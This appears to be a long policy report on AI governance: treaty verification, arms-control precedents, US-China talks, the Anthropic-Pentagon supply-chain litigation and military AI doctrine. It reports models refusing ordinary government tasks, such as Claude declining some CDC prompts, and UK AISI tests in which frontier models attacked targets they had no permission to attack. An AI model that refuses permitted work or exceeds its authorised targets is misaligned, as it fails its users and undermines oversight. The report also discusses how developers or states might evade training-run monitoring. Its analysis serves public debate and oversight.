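Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of these methods needed years of research. One exception was a tamper-resistant device, attached to existing chips, that might take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues were optimistic that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, but concluded that a cheater could probably evade the technical layers until much more work had been done.

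Physical access can often make up for missing technology, but it exposes more of a company's secrets. Daley thinks this could become a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis might not help, because software that can detect a hidden training run from power readings can also reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments. Researchers have shown how to limit such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

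### What sixty years of treaties suggest

Arms control offers plenty of experience with inspection between parties that distrust each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The study was done quickly, at a two-day research event in April 2026, but the patterns are clear.

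In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. These inspectors were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send data continuously. All ten promises not to interfere with another state's own surveillance, including its satellites, and all seven bans on concealment were in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that an AI treaty with more than two members should also protect states' own monitoring in this way.

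They propose a new organisation with three layers:

- A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a state's request.
- A sufficiently suspicious reading would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. States have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally, so no state would need to make the accusation.

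Because the database records only what negotiators agreed to, it is good evidence that international inspectors are practical when there are many parties, but it doesn't show that they detect more violations. An agreement between the United States and China alone might look more like the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A private contractor, Hercules, ran the Utah plant, so the United States has already let a rival's inspectors watch an American company.

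Andersson Sundén and colleagues admit the comparison has limits. An inspector can test for a banned chemical, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. And AI changes so quickly that inspection procedures would need constant revision.

Individual verification tools may be easier to copy than whole treaties. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. For each tool, the paper considers whether AI has an equivalent, how hard it would be to build, who would have to cooperate and how soon it could start. It describes three of the tools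 in detail.

She rated a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version gathers new material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking their part of it. She rated voluntary reports from developers, covering matters such as incidents and outside audits, as moderately feasible because companies would have to agree. She gave compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data centre a low rating because they would need an international body with the power to demand them. These inventories would be modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that countries must submit.

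The easiest tools are also the easiest to evade. A database of public information won't reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and any serious count of chips has to start with the compulsory inventory, which Krawec rates lowest. Her finding about how the IAEA combines its tools may be more useful. The agency compares a country's declarations with inspectors' measurements and information from other sources, so a country that cheats has to make all three agree.

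### How the chemical industry helped to write its own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for companies helping to design inspections of themselves. It bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and states began signing it in January 1993 after two decades of negotiation. Satellites could not verify the ban, because almost every chemical used in these weapons also has a peaceful use. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be converted into mustard agent in one step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress. Inspectors would therefore have to enter ordinary commercial plants.

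Part of the American chemical industry successfully lobbied the Senate against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later persuaded chemical companies that military work could ruin their reputations. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned over 90% of US capacity, began to support a ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected a better treaty if they took part in the talks, and they knew that opposing one would look bad.

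Scientists had already been bringing the two sides together. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes workshops run by Pugwash, an international scientists' movement, that included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s. In 1989 about 400 delegates met in Canberra, including representatives of companies that produced about 95% of the world's chemicals. An industry group then began meeting regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators, and its experts helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

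Industry also ran its own tests of the reporting and inspection rules, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*, and governments held trial inspections. In February 1992, Australia submitted a report on one such trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiated the treaty.

In June 1991, the companies made their most surprising proposal, asking for inspections of more plants. Negotiators had been planning to inspect plants, mostly in Western countries, that made dual-use chemicals. The trade associations suggested random inspections of any plant *capable* of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would share the burden more fairly among countries and make it riskier to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory.

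Governments adopted only part of this plan, which made inspections narrower than industry had wanted. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that US officials liked the plan at first, then realised that it would open sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries worried about their young chemical industries.

Companies won protection for their trade secrets. They can cover sensitive equipment, and governments can negotiate the terms of inspection for a particular site. For the most common industrial chemicals, inspectors must give 120 hours' notice and can stay for 24 hours. For more dangerous chemicals with some commercial use, they must give 48 hours' notice and can stay for 96 hours. A site in either category gets at most two routine inspections a year.

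The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 100 inspectors. Companies let the inspectors train at their plants but don't employ them, whereas American AI developers hire their own auditors. Each member country has a national authority that collects data from its companies and arranges the inspectors' visits.

### What did industry's help buy?

The chemical industry's help in writing the Chemical Weapons Convention produced procedures that worked in a real factory, and probably won some votes. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 to 26, only seven votes more than the required two-thirds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Opponents had warned of unconstitutional searches and industrial espionage at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.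 Those warnings were easier to answer because the main trade association could reply, "we helped write the provisions". Trapp, a former OPCW official, considers industry's support critical to ratification in many countries.

The drawbacks are harder to measure. A plant with five days' notice has time to hide something, and a one-day inspection can miss it. Relative to their size, small companies also had a heavier paperwork burden than the large ones that led the talks. However, before inspections began, the Office of Technology Assessment forecast that they would add only marginally to the risk of espionage, because spies already had many other methods.

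A limit on frontier training would restrict the main product of every AI developer involved, whereas chemical companies were helping to ban something they no longer sold. The chemical industry was also large and varied, so a rule that suited one company might hurt another 50. The United States has only about five leading AI developers, so each could calculate quite precisely how a threshold would affect itself and its rivals. Five days' notice would also be far too long for AI, since an operator can delete a log or copy a model elsewhere within hours.

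### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but their negotiations are far from establishing inspections. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them an "AI Dialogue".

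On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. Trump then announced they would create "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what these would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. The leaders' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in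 Miami.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and probably assign technical staff to the job. The United States has no federal reporting requirement, and California usually gives developers 15 days to report. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, a warning that reached Beijing two weeks later would do little good.

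Access to chips is another obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency that would certify each country's rules on frontier AI and reward members with access to advanced chips. But the United States has been moving towards denying China chips whatever it agrees to. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, and China objected. China may also want the chips less than it did. Bessent said it had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own, although he thought it was many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

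### Could developers write rules they can evade?

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments to build tools for pacing AI development. Governments could start researching them without waiting for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that many of these tools would also help a country check its own developers, so the research would still be useful if the talks with China failed.

The risk is that the companies would end up designing the tools. A developer might support a limit on training computation while knowing that its next method will need much less. It might ask inspectors to ignore small data centres and later spread its training across them, or claim that an embarrassing record is a trade secret. It could also disadvantage competitors by recommending expensive monitoring equipment that it had already installed. Chipmakers could gain from a treaty that required secure chips,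 because customers might have to replace the ones they have.

But no state could build this system alone. Daley points out that states would make the promises, while laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would carry out much of the work. Governments don't know what a frontier training run normally looks like, and inspectors need to know that to recognise an abnormal one.

The companies' interests also differ, so governments can check a developer's account of its training against a cloud provider's records, and a data centre's inventory against a chipmaker's sales. Taking advice mainly from developers would therefore be a mistake. Daley wants government agencies, all these kinds of companies and independent scientists to test the tools together, disclose the funding and have the results independently repeated. Seismologists and other experts spent two decades on similar work for the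 nuclear test ban. The work on AI could begin with unofficial trials. For example, a developer could lend a data centre to two teams, one trying to hide a training run and the other trying to find it.

Such trials could show how large a hidden run inspectors would probably miss, but governments would still have to decide how large a missed run they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could explain how often an underground explosion might be mistaken for an earthquake, but each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

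## Can a supplier limit what the military does with its model?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company insisted on keeping a limit on military use in its contract. Months later, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to a similar limit, which was to keep humans involved in military decisions.

A supplier can restrict military use by refusing to sell, writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks, or cutting off the service while the armed forces are relying on it. Anthropic wrote limits into its contract, but much of the government's case against the company was about refusals built into the model and a sudden loss of service.

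### How the talks failed

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, versions of the model built for national security work. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

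Anthropic's usage policy let the Department of War use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the kind of attack that worried Anthropic as one in which Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the weapon.

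At first the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it wanted to offer Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording, "any lawful use", in its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged drafts for three months.

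A military operation made the talks harder. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael told the California court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but officials had begun to wonder whether they could rely on Claude next time.

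On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude because it was too important to lose would be inconsistent with treating it as too dangerous to use.

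Amodei refused in public on 26 February. Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He issued the formal decisions on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement.

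### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
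| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the Section 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Lin decided that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary that may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin reasoned that Congress was concerned about covert acts such as hidden malicious code.

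The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't do either, and the government offered no evidence in reply. Once the department installs Claude Gov, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one.

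The government's lawyers then relied mainly on a loss of trust. Lin found that this distrust came largely from Anthropic's public criticism, so the measures were unlawful retaliation for its speech. She also found that they violated due process, because the government gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had not seriously considered less intrusive measures, as Section 3252 requires, and his lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin accepted throughout that the department may choose its own suppliers. When she first suspended the measures in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

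The D.C. Circuit had to interpret the broader definition in FASCSA, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this wording implies a bad motive. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that they took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic does control what Claude will do, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference.

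The majority found "ample support" for the designation. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure what the model would do. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage". The majority held on free speech that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. It also held that the department had satisfied due process by notifying the company promptly and then letting it respond. FASCSA allows later notice in urgent national security cases, and Hegseth had declared this one urgent.

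Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for favouring a dictionary over what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind.

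The majority's reading is broad enough to cover a company that sells the army mapping software programmed not to display certain sites, since that company has also controlled what its product will do. The secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work, but these findings protect suppliers only if judges examine them closely.

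### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government made the same point when it told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's ruling didn't help Anthropic there. Lin's order protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's attempt to cut it off from every defence contractor. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

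The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Lin concluded that the department was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the department was reacting to a contract dispute. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the angry public posts and the wider ban, which went far beyond what a buyer needs to change suppliers.

The two courts also disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its limits technically. Lin found that the limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The D.C. Circuit thought that Anthropic could enforce its contract by training the model. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot change an installed model but could train the next version to refuse more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped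 its claim about installed models and that the court then relied partly on possible updates.

There is little evidence of past refusals. The case described in most detail happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a refusal can surprise a government user, but it doesn't show that Claude Gov would refuse a military order.

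On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence for the forecast without a count of the petitions that the court turned down.

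In California, Lin's permanent injunction remained in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there by mid-October.

### How dependent was the government?

The Pentagon took months to stop using a product that it called an unacceptable risk. Hegseth's own announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave every part of it 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The United States was fighting at the time. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it did not want judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

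In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". So the military could replace Claude, but the statement doesn't show what the change cost or whether the replacements work as well. Replacing Claude was easier because other developers were willing to take Anthropic's place. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, the department would have had to accept them, force a company to supply it, or do without.

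Contractors had less time to adjust than the Pentagon did. Hegseth's first order took effect immediately and had no exceptions, so a company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either the army contract or Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the order on 26 March, but the FASCSA ban remains in force, so contractors still have to find and remove any Claude product they use in work for the Pentagon, including any inside another company's software.

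Some civilian agencies cut off access within hours of Trump's post, and the Treasury had done so by the end of the following week. Yet by April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the NSA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was removing one. The officials responsible either doubted that Anthropic was dangerous or needed Mythos enough to accept the danger.

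### The case for the supplier

Anthropic knows more than military commanders do about how Claude fails. Amodei told the department in January that the proposed limits were based on how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If the model mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher, nobody would be there to catch the mistake before it fired.

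The company can also argue that any seller may decline to sell, or may set terms that the buyer is free to reject. The department had accepted these terms for about two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

"Lawful" may also be a weaker protection than it sounds. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records that no staff could read together, and a model could turn them into a profile of every citizen. Congress might object, but only after learning of the practice.

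Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief that developers will build fewer safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main rivals, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The argument from knowledge works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic is well placed to answer the technical question of whether Claude can tell an ambulance from a launcher. Amodei also raised one technical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But how much surveillance a country should allow is mainly a question of values, which the public's representatives should answer. Even for weapons, knowing about a defect is a reason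 to warn the buyer, who might accept the risk in an emergency. To justify a ban, Anthropic also needs the right to decide what it will take part in.

### The case for the state

Voters can remove a president who orders an unjust operation, and Congress can forbid the operation or refuse to fund it, but neither can remove Amodei. He also doesn't see the intelligence behind an operation, so he may object to one he would support if he knew the reasons.

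A military also has to plan on its equipment working. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. (The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.) The risk grows with the number of suppliers. If an operation used software from twenty companies and each prohibited different uses, a commander would need twenty sets of legal advice, and an enemy who learned the rules could exploit them.

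The next supplier's limits may also be less appealing. People who are glad that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance might object if another company barred the military from using its model to defend Taiwan.

The Pentagon said it did not want the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions should have barely constrained it. But the department could still reasonably worry about who would interpret them. "Human involvement" might mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person switches on a system that then carries out a hundred strikes. If the department and Anthropic disagreed about the meaning during a battle, the contract would give the company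 grounds to object.

Anthropic made this worry more plausible. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders suggested that the department could call them when it needed an exception to a limit. This would have made the policy more flexible, but the department would not have time to wait for an answer while a missile was approaching.

Some of the government's arguments are weaker. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with all of them, including those whose makers accept every lawful use.

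Under the democratic argument, the state has the right to decide what its forces do and to reject a supplier whose terms interfere with those decisions. The argument doesn't require every company to sell to the state or justify harming a company's unrelated business because its chief executive refused.

### Which limits are acceptable?

| What the supplier does | Did Anthropic do it? | Whose argument is stronger |
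|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell | No | The supplier's, if the state can buy elsewhere |
| Limits use by contract | Yes, with two bans | The supplier's, if the terms are clear before anyone relies on the model |
| Trains the model to refuse | Yes in general; the courts differ on whether it could enforce its military limits this way | Depends on whether the buyer knows about the refusals and can test for them |
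| Cuts off service during an operation | No, and it could not do so with Claude Gov | The state's |

If a company refuses to sell its model to the military, the military never comes to depend on it, so there is little reason to fear a wartime veto. The exception is a company whose product the country badly needs and nobody else can make. The Defense Production Act exists partly for such cases, though it is doubtful whether the government could use it to make a company retrain a model rather than supply the existing one.

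Contract limits also leave the state free to choose, provided it understands them before it signs. Most of the danger comes from vague wording. A contract could define how much human control a weapon needs and let a named official at the department settle urgent disputes. The supplier could seek remedies later, in court or when the contract ends. It would then have no say over an operation in progress, but it could still stop selling to a customer that ignored its terms.

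Refusals built into a model are more dangerous because the user may discover them at a critical moment. But they can also prevent the worst misuse, and few people would want Anthropic to remove the training that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons. A supplier should therefore tell the military about every refusal it has deliberately built in. The department already tests Claude Gov with prompts that resemble real tasks. But testers cannot try every situation, so the department should not rely on a single model for a system that must respond within seconds.

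The state's argument is strongest against a supplier that cuts off service during an operation. Even a company with a good objection could cause deaths by acting on it then. Anthropic couldn't have cut off Claude Gov, but a developer can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to comply with the export-control directive. A military that depends on such a service should insist on its own copy of the model, or on enough notice to replace the service. Hegseth gave his department up to six months to replace Claude.

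## Who should write military doctrine for frontier AI?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms and refusals trained into a model, but most of the rules on how soldiers may use AI come from other sources. Before a model suggests a target, someone must have decided how long an officer should spend checking it, what would justify rejecting it, and who signs the order. These are questions of doctrine. In the United States, the armed forces write doctrine, but Congress, suppliers and other countries also have some claim to limit what it may allow.

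### The layers of rules

| Layer | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and long practice | Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants |
| Statute | Congress | The Pentagon must tell Congress when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons |
| Executive policy | The president, the defense secretary and their deputies | A weapon that selects its own targets needs senior approval |
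| Doctrine | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the military services | An officer must check each proposed target against a second source (invented) |
| Rules for an operation | Commanders, under rules their superiors approve | No strikes near a certain hospital this week (invented) |
| Contract | The department and the supplier | No use for mass surveillance of Americans |
| The model's refusals | The developer | The model declines to help make a biological weapon |

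Each of the first five layers must fit within the ones above it. A commander can't permit an attack that the law of war forbids, but can set stricter limits for a particular operation. Contract terms bind only the department and its supplier. A refusal trained into the model differs from the other layers because it can block a lawful order that everyone in authority has approved.

Some layers are also much easier to ignore than others. In 2021 the Pentagon sent a memo with six tenets for building AI weapons responsibly, including continued monitoring of the technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later surveyed officials in charge of ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets,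 and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets came in a memo, not a binding department instruction. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it can't establish how common the problem is. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest.

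### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not say which levels are appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

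The directive instead requires two rounds of approval. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it. Before the forces can use the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its operator intended. They also check that testers have tried it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that its users have suitable training and doctrine. Somebody should therefore have written doctrine for the weapon before it reaches this second approval.

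Weapons that don't need these approvals include supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for frontier AI. A weapon can find, identify and rank potential targets and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as a person makes the final selection. Software that only analyses intelligence may not count as a weapon, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, even though hacking is among the things frontier models do best. In UK AISI's tests, frontier models attacked targets they had no permission to attack.

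*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the most influential uses of AI under review, but it would also greatly increase the number of systems that three busy officials must examine, since a general-purpose model may contribute to thousands of tasks, only some of which lead to an attack. Reviewing each targeting application separately would be more practical than reviewing every model.

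It's hard to judge how well the approvals work, because the Pentagon rarely discusses them. In 2023, Breaking Defense concluded from one official statement that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the department had waived the review. Later statements were more ambiguous. In June 2026, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

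### Orders to move faster

In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth required "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts, told the department to become an "AI-first" force, and set a goal of giving military users the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that could waive the department's own requirements, which include most of the safeguards in Directive 3000.09, but not those set by statute. Adopting a new model every few months is also hard to reconcile with the directive's rule that testers must re-examine a weapon after changes to its software.

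President Trump went further on 5 June with NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

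The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. An annual review is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly. But officials could use each review to remove a safeguard that had delayed a popular project, and the public might find out only afterwards.

### How lawyers review a new weapon

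Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review. The Pentagon's lawyers traditionally ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a treaty bans it. For an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires them to complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before the military uses it.

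Lawyers can assess a new bullet by studying test results for a few and expecting the rest to behave the same way. But an AI model may identify tanks reliably in a desert and confuse them with tractors in farmland. Its performance may also change with a new version, or when an operator words a request differently. A lawyer therefore needs to know which version the testers used and how often it was wrong for each kind of target and surroundings.

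The supplier holds much of this information. The directive makes the military organisation that develops or buys a weapon responsible for testing it, and requires that relevant staff be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources. It doesn't list the documents a supplier must hand over, so the department has to obtain them through the contract. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary systems to check them properly. It also says the department has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

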